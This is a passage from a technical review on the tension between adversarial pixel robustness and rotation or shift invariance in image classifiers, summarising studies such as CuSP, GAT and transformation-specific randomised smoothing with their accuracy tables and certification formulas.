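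*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning*, a 2026 paper, found a similar weakness in a rotation-equivariant quantum classifier. Attacks on it worked largely through ring averages, the mean brightness at each distance from the centre of the picture. A rotation leaves these averages unchanged, just as a circular shift leaves overall brightness unchanged. Removing this information made the classifier more robust and reduced its accuracy on untouched pictures less than adversarial training did. The removal doesn't break the symmetry, so in this case the weakness came from one fragile feature that invariance permits. But the attacks were made on other networks, and an attacker with full access to the quantum classifier might do better.

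### Training on rotated pictures

Kamath and colleagues trained networks on randomly rotated images, increasing the largest rotation in steps from 0 to 180 degrees. They also trained networks on increasingly large shifts and on combinations of shifts and rotations. On CIFAR-10, as the range of training rotations grew, a VGG16 network kept its labels under larger rotations, but pixel noise changed more of its labels. When the network was trained on the full range, noise of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, changed over half of them. The same pattern appeared in networks with equivariant layers and in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

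These curves count unchanged labels, right or wrong, so a drop in ordinary accuracy doesn't automatically lower them. The researchers also found that the average distance from unrotated test images to the decision boundary shrank as the training rotations grew. The theorems about invariance and margins would predict this, but it may also happen because learning every orientation is harder and leaves the network less confident in all its answers.

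At the usual budget, the useful comparison is between two VGG16 networks that Kamath and colleagues trained on pixel attacks, one with upright pictures and one with rotations of up to 180 degrees. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Untouched | Randomly rotated | Under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89 | 33.99 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, with rotations | 85.00 | 83.78 | 0.00 |
| Pixel attacks | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
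| Pixel attacks, with rotations | 54.60 | 53.69 | 32.79 |

Adding rotations to pixel training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points, far more than the spread between repeated runs, which was below one point. But accuracy on untouched pictures fell by more than 25 points. Dividing one by the other gives the share of correctly classified pictures that survive the attack:

$$\frac{44.88}{80.08}\approx56\%\qquad\qquad\frac{32.79}{54.60}\approx60\%$$

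The survival share went up slightly. If it had stayed at 56%, the network with rotations would have had a pixel accuracy of 30.6%, slightly below its actual 32.79%. So the whole 12-point loss could come from pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack. This fits poorly with the theory that invariance moves correctly classified pictures closer to the boundary.

It doesn't refute the theory either, because the two shares are computed over different pictures. The network with rotations classifies only 54.60% of the test set correctly, and those are probably the easier pictures, which tend to withstand noise better. If they include every picture on which the upright network survives the attack, the upright network's survival share on them would be $44.88/54.60\approx82\%$, and the drop to 60% would be a serious loss of robustness. Attacking only the pictures that both networks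 classify correctly would settle the question.

A lack of capacity may explain much of the fall in ordinary accuracy. Training on rotations lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by 8 points without pixel training and by 25 points with it, perhaps because VGG16 could learn either task but not both in the time it had. Rotations of 180 degrees are also much harder to learn than the 30 degrees allowed to an RT attacker. In the 2022 experiment, which used the smaller range and a larger network, the share of correctly classified pictures that noise could make the network misclassify rose only from 38% to 40 or 41%. If rotation training does harm beyond the general difficulty of the task, that small rise is a better estimate of it than the 12 points.

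### Networks with symmetry built in

Wang and colleagues, whose study appeared at NeurIPS 2025, report that equivariant layers make a network much more robust without any adversarial training. They attacked their networks with PGD and with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the gradient. The numbers below are accuracies under PGD on CIFAR-10, in per cent, and the researchers' slides supply those for the ordinary network:

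| Network | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 layers | 11.0 | – | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary design with adversarial training | 67.0 | 54.0 | 42.1 | – |
| Equivariant to quarter-turns, 10 layers | 65.0 | 52.4 | 37.8 | 12.5 |

The best of their mixed designs, which runs ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant layers side by side, did about as well, with 64.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 29.6%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary network. They trained the mixed designs and the ordinary network five times each, and the results varied by less than a percentage point on average.

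If these numbers are right, a plain ten-layer network trained without attacks is nearly as robust as one trained on attacks throughout, which would be remarkable. The RT networks in the 2022 experiment were very stable under rotation but had zero accuracy under pixel attacks with a budget of 0.031. Kamath and colleagues also tested networks equivariant to quarter-turns, and rotation training made those less robust.

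There are several reasons to suspect that the attacks were too weak. Wang and colleagues give the budgets but not the number of PGD steps, and they didn't run AutoAttack. A budget of 0.10 is more than three times the usual one, and 12.5% accuracy at that budget is surprising for a network without adversarial training. A gradient that gives PGD little help, as in the example of the rounded colour values, could produce such a result. The researchers could have checked this easily by testing the network on pictures that had already fooled the ordinary one.

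Their other results also make symmetry an unlikely explanation. One design has the same three parallel kinds of layer as the best mixed design, but combines their outputs with learned weights instead of joining them. Its ten-layer version had almost no accuracy under PGD at the larger budgets. A design with the layers in sequence also failed. If equivariant layers protected a network by themselves, the way they are combined shouldn't matter so much.

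The best mixed design did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted pictures. At an attack budget of 0.01, its accuracy on pictures whose brightness had changed was 8.4%, compared with 14.8% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 65%. Of the four mixed designs, only the one with ordinary and rotation-equivariant layers side by side did better than the ordinary network on average, with 13.6% against 7.3%. A change of brightness is mild, so a fall from 65% to 8% suggests either that the robustness on clean pictures was very brittle or that the two experiments used different attacks or networks.

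Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used small data sets and common attacks, and that they didn't measure the extra computation. They also don't report how often a rotation changes their networks' labels. An equivariant network keeps track of orientation in its internal features and becomes invariant only if its last layers discard that information. So even if the gain persisted under a stronger attack, that wouldn't show that invariance caused it.

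An older experiment on similar networks found no such benefit. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared three kinds of rotation-equivariant network with their ordinary counterparts. FGSM and DeepFool fooled nearly all of them completely, and the researchers saw no significant added robustness. But DeepFool keeps enlarging the perturbation until the label changes, so a success rate near 100% is normal and can hide differences in how much noise it needed. The result makes a large gain in pixel robustness from equivariance less plausible, but doesn't rule out a small gain or loss. Equivariance did help against rotations of up to 10 degrees, lowering the average success rate of these attacks on CIFAR-10 from 77.9% to 52.1%.

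### Moving the attacked picture

Invariance to shifts, by definition, removes one defence, which is to shift a picture slightly before classifying it in the hope of spoiling noise that an attacker has fitted to exact pixel positions. *SmoothShift* (2026) applies this defence to models that answer questions about pictures or describe them. Small circular shifts restored much of the performance lost to attacks, and reduced performance on untouched pictures only slightly. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence.

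On an exactly shift-invariant network, the same defence could do nothing. With $T$ for the shift and $\delta$ for the noise,

$$f(T(x+\delta))=f(x+\delta)$$

so a picture that fools the network before the shift fools it afterwards as well. The defence depends on the network being less stable around attacked pictures than around natural ones.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) takes several shifted or rotated copies of an image, realigns their internal features and combines them. On a ResNet-50, shifts worked better than rotations at the stronger settings. The paper attributes this partly to convolutional networks being roughly equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, so shifted features line up better. Approximate symmetry therefore helps here, but exact symmetry would again make the defense ineffective, because the realigned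 features would all be identical and combining them would change nothing.

### Does pixel training make networks less stable under transformations?

Kamath and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training networks on pixel attacks with increasingly large budgets and measuring how often a random rotation or shift changed the label. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rate of invariance fell as the attack budget rose. The same happened on CIFAR-10 when they trained with TRADES.

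The smaller margins of adversarially trained networks could explain part of this, since the same logit change alters more labels. The effect on accuracy for rotated pictures can also be small. In the table of VGG16 networks, pixel training lowered accuracy on randomly rotated pictures from 33.99% to 33.07%, although accuracy on upright pictures fell by 13 points.

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst transformation instead of a random one, and their results differ between data sets. These are their accuracies in per cent:

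| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, pixel-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 98.65 | 92.62 | 80.21 |
| One random transformation | 94.23 | 88.02 | 60.93 | 58.33 |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98 | 72.03 | 24.71 | 20.98 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80 | 34.13 | 66.17 | 59.02 |
| Grid, both | 26.02 | 1.20 | 2.80 | 6.02 |

On MNIST, pixel training removed almost all of the network's robustness to combined rotations and shifts. The loss comes from the shifts, since accuracy against rotations alone rose by a point. The pixel-trained network may depend on strong evidence at fixed positions, like the one-pixel classifier in the example of the white and black dots.

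On CIFAR-10, there is little sign of harm beyond the general loss of accuracy. As a share of accuracy on unmodified images, accuracy under the worst shift rose from 71% to 74%, and accuracy under the worst rotation fell from 27% to 26%. Accuracy against both together rose from 2.8% to 6.0%, so both networks still fail on almost all images. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, RT accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 26% to between 16% and 19% with pixel training. The two studies used different networks and grids, and each figure is from a single training run, so the direction of the effect on CIFAR-10 remains unclear.

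Under Engstrom and colleagues' gradient search, the pixel-trained network had 81.23% accuracy on MNIST and the ordinary network had 79.84%, so that search would not have revealed the collapse.

Adversarial training on pixels and shift invariance also seem to affect a network's features differently. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) measures curvature, which is how sharply a network's features change direction from one video frame to the next. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training greatly reduced curvature, bringing it below that of the raw pixels. The curvature of a shift-invariant version differed only slightly from that of the ordinary network. This suggests that making a network more stable under shifts has little of the effect that adversarial training has on its features, although curvature isn't a measure of robustness.

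### Ignoring changes that alter the true label

In this literature, "too much invariance" also has a meaning unrelated to rotation. A network trained against large pixel perturbations may learn to ignore changes that turn the picture into something else. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting pictures invariance adversarial examples. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the network's label but not the true one, an invariance adversarial example changes the true label, for instance from 3 to 5, while the network still outputs 3.

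They made such examples on MNIST, where networks can withstand pixel budgets as large as 0.3 or 0.4. For each digit, a program looked for the closest digit of another class, rotating and shifting the candidates a little to improve the match, and used it to guide a change within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

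| Budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

An earlier defence is proven to classify at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 examples at that budget, the defended network gave the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with the proof. It agreed with the people who labelled the altered digits only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the digits altered by hand. The proof is sound, but it assumes that no change within the budget can alter what the digit is.

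More robust networks did worse on these examples. On the program's successful examples at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. Those percentages come from only 21 pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose.

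Such networks can still score well on the test set because it contains clues that are robust but unreliable. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and noise of 0.4 doesn't erase this clue, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues built a small model of the problem. The true label is the sign of one feature with the value ½ or −½, and in the cleaned-up training data a second feature, with the value 1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign. A classifier that uses only the second feature resists noise of up to 0.99. But noise just above ½ can reverse the true label without changing this classifier's prediction.

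Invariance to rotation is harmless in this sense as long as the rotation doesn't change the true label, and it can reduce the other problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits that they rotated and shifted slightly, then attacked with pixel noise. These networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels more often than those of networks trained on noise alone, though still less often than those of an undefended network. They were also harder to train to high robust accuracy as the noise budget grew.

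Some of that lost robust accuracy on MNIST is not a real loss, because at a budget of 0.4, and sometimes at 0.3, an attacker can turn one digit into another, and a network that correctly reports the new digit counts as fooled. Rotations and shifts make this more common, since a slightly moved 3 may lie closer to some 5 than the original did. Part of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of robustness on MNIST may therefore come from budgets that are too large. This is much less of a concern for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 0.031. Yang and colleagues found no test picture within 0.22 of a training picture of another class, and the perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues cite as changing what people see in CIFAR-10 pictures are about three to four times the usual budget.

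## Which training methods give robustness to both at once?

A network can become fairly robust to both rotation and pixel noise if its training includes both until the end. This usually lowers pixel accuracy by several points. As in the 2022 experiment, networks trained on combined examples do best against combined attacks.

### Penalising logit changes under rotation

The most direct way to make logits stable is to penalise any change in them. Fanny Yang, Zuowen Wang and Christina Heinze-Deml did this in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Their training objective is

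$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in A_{\text{RT}}(x)}L(f(x'),y)+\lambda\max_{x'\in A_{\text{RT}}(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

The first term asks for the right answer on the worst transformed copy, and the second is the squared logit change, with weight $\lambda$. Another version replaces the squared change with the KL divergence between the softmax probabilities. The researchers trained with worst-of-10 and tested with the 775-point grid search. These are average accuracies over five runs, in per cent:

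| Training | CIFAR-10 untouched | CIFAR-10 RT | SVHN untouched | SVHN RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| One random transformation | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| Worst of ten, no penalty | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Worst of ten, logit penalty | 90.53 | 77.06 | 96.53 | 92.55 |
| Worst of ten, KL penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |

On both data sets, the penalties removed a fifth or more of the errors that remained after training on the worst of ten copies. They also worked better than building symmetry into the network. A network equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections had an RT accuracy of 16.85% on CIFAR-10, which rose to 71.64% after training on random rotations.

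Adding a penalty lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by about a point on CIFAR-10 but raised it slightly on SVHN. Fanny Yang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, RT robustness is possible without losing any ordinary accuracy. The proof assumes that each picture belongs to exactly one set of transformed copies, and that the label probabilities are the same for every copy in a set. The best prediction for one copy is then the best for all of them, so an ideal classifier loses no accuracy by treating them alike. The proof doesn't apply to pixel attacks, because the balls of permitted noise around different pictures can overlap. Strictly speaking, limited rotations overlap too, since a picture tilted by 20 degrees is within 30 degrees of both the upright version and one tilted by 50.

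The researchers didn't run a pixel attack. But if the first term uses the original image, the version with the KL penalty is the same as TRADES with RT transformations. The networks that Rowe and colleagues trained with that method had no pixel robustness.

### Why training in two stages fails

Kamath and colleagues found that when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 against one attack and then against the other, it lost the robustness it had learned first. Their alternative, CuSP, rotates each training picture at random, adds PGD noise to the rotated picture, and makes both changes larger as training goes on. The main version starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees and noise of up to 2/255, then moves to 150 degrees and 4/255, and finally to 180 degrees and 8/255. Each increase coincides with a drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. The first drop comes at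 epoch 75, so the network trains for a long time on the easiest examples.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for a VGG16 network, with PGD at the full budget of 8/255:

| Training | Untouched | Randomly rotated | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks, then rotations | 85.46 | 83.99 | 0.00 |
| Rotations, then pixel attacks | 81.03 | 33.19 | 45.80 |
| Rotations, then both together | 60.27 | 59.02 | 35.94 |
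| CuSP, only the rotations grow | 58.08 | 55.54 | 35.57 |
| CuSP, only the noise grows | 62.17 | 61.07 | 33.63 |
| CuSP, both grow | 64.96 | 61.41 | 36.01 |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

A network loses its robustness to pixel attacks or rotations when later training leaves them out. Plain rotation training after pixel-attack training reduced pixel robustness from 44.88% to zero. When the order was reversed, accuracy on rotated pictures ended at 33.19%, no better than for a network trained only on pixel attacks.

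Most of CuSP's advantage on rotated pictures comes from starting with weak noise, which raises accuracy by about 6 points over using the full noise budget from the start. Gradually increasing the rotations as well adds about 2 points under PGD. Compared with training on full-strength rotations and noise from the start, the best version gains 4 points under PGD and 12 on unmodified pictures, but the share of correctly classified pictures that survive the noise falls from 60% to 56%. CuSP therefore seems to help mainly by making the network a better classifier, and much less by making its correct answers harder to overturn. Although CuSP trains on composite examples, Kamath and colleagues report accuracy under rotation and noise only separately.

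Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, offer an explanation for the forgetting. Let $R$ be the average loss under two attacks, and suppose that training on one of them moves the network's weights by a distance $d$. If $\psi$ is the angle between the downhill direction for that attack and the downhill direction for $R$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the steepest curvature of $R$, then $R$ changes by at most about

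$$-\|\nabla R\|\,d\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}d^2$$

This is negative only while $d<2\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi/\lambda_{\max}$. A small step towards robustness to one attack can help on average, but a long one can undo the gain, and the maximum useful step length shrinks to zero as the two directions approach a right angle. The formula explains why switching often between attacks is safer than finishing with one before starting the next, but it is a local approximation, so it can't predict a collapse to zero.

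### Balancing several attacks

Wang, Wei and colleagues applied this idea to 21 attacks, including three kinds of limited noise, fog, blur and several distortions, but not simple rotation. They started from networks already trained against noise. Their method picks one attack per training step, favouring those that have recently improved robustness, but still tries the others often enough to keep its estimates up to date.

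On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.8%. Picking attacks at random gave 51.4%, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. A method that computes all 21 attacks at every step reached 52.1% but took about twenty times as long. Keeping all the attacks in training evidently matters most, and the rule for choosing among them makes little difference. This supports the simple random choice in TRADES-All. But the researchers tested the attacks one at a time, so their average doesn't show how robust the network is to a combination of them.

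Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, adjust the weight of each attack instead. They combine four losses: $L_0$ on untouched pictures, and $L_1$ to $L_3$ under pixel attacks, flow attacks and RT attacks. A flow attack moves individual pixels slightly, which warps the picture locally. During training, a program recalculates the weights $\alpha_i$ by solving

$$\min_\alpha\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_iL_i-\alpha_jL_j)^2\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r,\quad\sum_{i=0}^{3}\alpha_i=1,\quad\alpha_i\ge0$$

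This keeps the weighted losses as equal as possible, so no attack dominates. A larger $r$ shifts weight from clean images to the attacks.

Averaged over attacks of different strengths on CIFAR-10, this method scored 51.7% against pixel attacks and 66.4% against RT attacks. Equal weights gave 49.7% and 65.0%, so the gain is small. The gain is larger when the training noise is too strong. With a budget of 16/255 and $r=4.0$, adjusting the weights raised accuracy on unmodified images from 56.4% to 71.7% and the RT score from 51.4% to 59.7%, but lowered the pixel score by less than a point.

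The RT scores may overstate robustness, because Sun and colleagues search for transformations by following the gradient. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, this method missed most of the failures that a grid search found. The 57.3% that Sun and colleagues report for their ordinary network against RT attacks is therefore probably too high.

They measured how sensitive the output is to each pixel and found that networks trained on pixel attacks depend on relatively few pixels, mostly along the outline of the object. Networks trained on RT attacks are sensitive to many more pixels, which fits the theory that invariance spreads a classifier's weight over many positions. Robustness to flow attacks increased with pixel robustness on all three data sets they tried, so the conflict doesn't extend to every kind of spatial change.

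### Six attacks in a chain

Generalized adversarial training (GAT), by Hsiung and colleagues, trains directly on long combinations of attacks. The attacker may change the hue to anything on the colour wheel, scale saturation and contrast by factors between 0.7 and 1.3, shift brightness by up to 0.2, rotate the image by up to 10 degrees, and add pixel noise of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet.

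The attacker applies these changes one after another, taking ten gradient steps to choose the strength of each before moving on to the next. Six attacks have 720 possible orders, so the program learns a good one:

1. It keeps a table $Z$ of weights, one for each attack in each position. Every row and column adds up to 1.
2. It creates a blended picture. At each position, it applies all six attacks and averages the results according to that row's weights.
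3. It computes how the loss on the blended picture changes with each weight, adds this gradient to $Z$, takes exponentials and rescales the rows and columns to add up to 1 again.
4. It chooses the order that best fits the new weights and attacks the real picture in that order.

The program repeats this up to five times and stops as soon as the network makes a mistake. In the paper's supplementary material, Hsiung and colleagues also try choosing the strengths of all the changes at once. On CIFAR-10, this fooled a TRADES network on 74% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 98% for the step-by-step attack. A perfect joint search could never do worse than the step-by-step attack, so the result only shows how hard it is to search over all the changes together.

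GAT starts from a network that already resists pixel attacks and continues training it on pictures that have gone through the whole chain. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for 34-layer wide residual networks:

| Training | Untouched | Rotation | Pixel | Hue, rotation and pixel | All except pixel | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
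| TRADES, pixel attacks only | 84.9 | 77.5 | 55.8 | 19.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GAT, random order | 83.4 | 79.5 | 43.6 | 34.0 | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| GAT, learned order | 83.2 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 21.9 |

GAT improves accuracy against all six attacks from 1.5% to about 22%, at a cost of 9 points or more under pixel noise alone. Surprisingly, the ordinary network withstands the five changes without noise better than the TRADES network does. The same holds on ImageNet, where Hsiung and colleagues added the attacks one by one to a ResNet-50:

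| Attacks so far | Ordinary | Pixel-trained | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Hue | 50.9 | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| and saturation | 45.8 | 33.9 | 48.2 |
| and rotation | 33.4 | 21.9 | 44.5 |
| and brightness | 25.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| and contrast | 21.1 | 9.0 | 38.9 |
| and pixel noise | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Hsiung and colleagues also trained on pixel attacks over pictures with random rotations and colour changes, starting from the TRADES network. Accuracy against all six attacks was only 9.8%, so searching for the most harmful rotations and colour changes, instead of using random ones, roughly doubled it. When they ran GAT with the TRADES loss instead of the plain loss on the attacked picture, the wide residual network's accuracy against all six attacks was 5.0% instead of 20.1%. They don't give the weight of the penalty, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap. Still,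 penalising output changes, which helped against rotation alone, worked poorly against the full chain of attacks.

*STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to face recognition. During training, it alters a face's apparent age, pose or expression, then adds PGD noise to the altered picture. One reason for combining the two was DiffPrivate, an existing attack that makes visible edits of this kind and probably adds adversarial noise as well, since it succeeds much less often after JPEG compression, which removes faint noise but leaves such edits in place. The training raised accuracy under DiffPrivate by up to 46.3%, although the networks had never trained on that attack. Including the noise didn't reduce robustness to edits alone.

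### Do single-attack scores predict the composite score?

If a picture's chance of surviving noise didn't depend on whether it had survived the transformation, one could calculate composite accuracy from the separate scores:

$$\text{expected accuracy}=\frac{\text{accuracy under transformation}\times\text{accuracy under noise}}{\text{accuracy on untouched pictures}}$$

Here is how this estimate compares with the measured accuracy, in per cent, for the networks of Hsiung and colleagues and of Rowe and colleagues:

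| Network | Transformation before the noise | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-trained, ImageNet | Rotation up to 10° | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| GAT, ImageNet | Rotation up to 10° | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Rotation and four colour changes | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| GAT, learned order, CIFAR-10 | Rotation and four colour changes | 37.8 | 21.9 |
| Union, $\beta=6$, CIFAR-10 | RT, up to 30° and 3 pixels | 46.3 | 14.3 |
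| TRADES-All, $\beta=6$, CIFAR-10 | RT, up to 30° and 3 pixels | 44.9 | 35.3 |

The estimate is good for small rotations, even for a network that never trained on the combination. It is much too high for larger or more varied changes, and the error is greatest for the union network. Hsiung and colleagues looked for the worst angle by gradient search, so a thorough grid search might find more failures at 10 degrees too. Their chain of six attacks doesn't always put the noise last, so those two rows are only a rough comparison.

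The two-attack tests also confirm that the order of the attacks matters. Rotation followed by noise fooled the pixel-trained ImageNet network on 60.6% of the pictures it had classified correctly, while noise followed by rotation fooled it on 52.5%. For GAT, the rates were 60.8% and 56.5%.

Ranking networks by a single score works no better. Hsiung and colleagues give CIFAR-10 results for ten adversarially trained networks, four of them GAT networks. Across the ten, accuracy under AutoAttack has a rank correlation of −0.41 with accuracy against all six attacks. Accuracy under rotation alone has a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy against all six, which could just barely be chance with ten networks. The four GAT networks rank in the same order under AutoAttack as they do against all six attacks. AutoAttack accuracy may therefore help to choose between networks with the same kind of composite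 training, but not between different kinds of training.

Hsiung and colleagues also compared ten leading networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 between AutoAttack and the two versions of their composite attack. They conclude that testing with pixel noise alone is inadequate. But the rank correlation between the random-order and learned-order versions was only 0.16. With so little agreement between two versions of the same attack, the rankings are too noisy for the low correlation with AutoAttack to prove much. The large differences between GAT and the other networks are better evidence for their conclusion.

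### Pixel robustness on CIFAR-10 today

Pixel robustness has improved a great deal since most of these experiments. The best network in Bunzel's survey of July 2026, a wide residual network with 94 layers, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 22 points more than the best pixel network in the 2022 study. Nothing on the survey's list is newer than 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer, which also scores 95.76% on unaltered images, about 2 points more than the wide residual network.

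Much of the progress comes from extra training images made by image generators. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer using TRADES with $\beta=3$ and varied the share of generated images. With only the real CIFAR-10 images, the model had 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 77.2% on unmodified images. With nine generated images for every real one, these accuracies rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. Robust accuracy probably has a ceiling, however. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which it levels off near 90% as networks and data sets grow, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

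These records also cover only one kind of noise. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points for ten networks from the leaderboard. This is presumably the accuracy they lose when the attacker may limit the noise in other ways, such as by its $\ell_2$ length.

Extra data might help composite training just as much, especially since generated data helped the transformer most on untouched pictures, where CuSP and GAT both lose accuracy. But nobody seems to have published composite tests of recent large vision models. Hsiung and colleagues tested nothing larger than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and Wu and colleagues attacked their transformer only with pixel noise, so we don't know how much of its 75% would remain if the attacker rotated the picture first.

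## Can stability under transformations be turned into a guarantee?

Stability can be turned into a guarantee for some transformations, but the proven guarantees allow only very little added noise. A guarantee has to hold even for transformations nobody tried, so estimating stability from samples isn't enough. Randomised smoothing solves this by replacing the network's answer with a vote over its answers to many randomly changed copies of the input. The distribution of the random changes limits how fast the result of the vote can shift, for any network.

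### Averaging over random transformations

Suppose that $T(x;\alpha)$ adds $\alpha$ to every colour value, and the attacker chooses $\alpha$. The smoothed classifier draws random amounts $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. It brightens the submitted picture by each amount and predicts the label that the network gives most often. The true class $y$ gets the share

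$$h(\alpha)=\Pr_\varepsilon\big[\text{label}(T(T(x;\alpha);\varepsilon))=y\big]$$

Brightening by $\alpha$ and then by $\varepsilon$ is the same as brightening once by $\alpha+\varepsilon$. The attack therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to $\alpha$.

The slope of $h$ is the average of $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ over all draws, with the draws that the network doesn't label $y$ counted as zero. For a given share, the slope is steepest if the network is right for every draw above some threshold and wrong for every draw below it. This worst case gives

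$$|h'(\alpha)|\le\frac1\sigma\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(h(\alpha))\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\Big|\frac{d}{d\alpha}\Phi^{-1}(h(\alpha))\Big|\le\frac1\sigma$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations (0 for 50%, 1.64 for 95%). The converted share has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any network at all. Since $y$ wins as long as its share is above one half, the label is safe for every

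$$|\alpha|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(h(0))$$

With $\sigma=0.3$ and a share of 95%, a brightness change of up to 0.49 in either direction cannot alter the label. The converted share acts as the margin. Fischer and colleagues proved the same result for several parameters at once. *Position* (2025) reports that, among the ways to derive such guarantees, reasoning from the worst possible network has worked best.

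The method still uses sampling, but only to estimate an average, which a finite sample can bound with a stated confidence. A finite sample can't bound the maximum over all of an attacker's choices. Even if 10,000 draws all agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that at least 99.93% of all possible draws would agree, which limits the guaranteed safe distance to about $3.2\sigma$. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each picture.

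### Transformations that combine

The argument depends on two brightness changes adding up to one. *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, calls a transformation resolvable if two applications in a row always equal a single one with some combined parameter:

$$T(T(x;\alpha);\beta)=T(x;\gamma_\alpha(\beta))$$

The function $\gamma_\alpha$ must also be smooth and one-to-one. For brightness, it is simply $\alpha+\beta$. Gaussian blur works the same way if the parameter is the squared radius of the blur. Brightness and contrast together are resolvable too, but their parameters don't simply add. If the transformation is $e^k(x+b)$, applying $(k_1,b_1)$ and then $(k_2,b_2)$ gives

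$$e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\big)$$

so the combined brightness parameter depends on the first contrast change.

Real image files complicate this because they can't store values above 1. A value of 0.8 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1, and darkening it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. *TSS* leaves out this clipping, so its guarantees for brightness and contrast apply to unclipped values.

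It also treats whole-pixel shifts as additive if reflected pixels fill the gaps, which isn't strictly true. If a row of four pixels moves one place to the right and then back, the last pixel is lost and a reflected one takes its place. Additivity holds exactly for shifts that wrap around. For shifts that leave black gaps, one can instead check every allowed shift, since there are finitely many.

Rotation with interpolation isn't resolvable, because two turns don't give quite the same picture as one turn by the combined angle.

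### General Lipschitz

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, extended the slope argument to any composition of resolvable transformations. Let $\beta$ now stand for all of the attacker's parameters. They bound the slope of the true class's share by a product, $p(h)\,g(\beta)$, whose first factor depends only on the share and whose second depends only on the parameters. They then define

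$$\xi(h)=\int\frac{dh}{p(h)}$$

and add up $g$ along a path from "no change" to $\beta$, which gives $\hat g(\beta)$. The label is safe everywhere on that path if

$$\hat g(\beta)<\xi(\tfrac12)-\xi(1-h)$$

where $h$ is the share on the untouched picture. For a single additive parameter, $\xi(h)=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(h)$ and the condition reduces to the earlier one.

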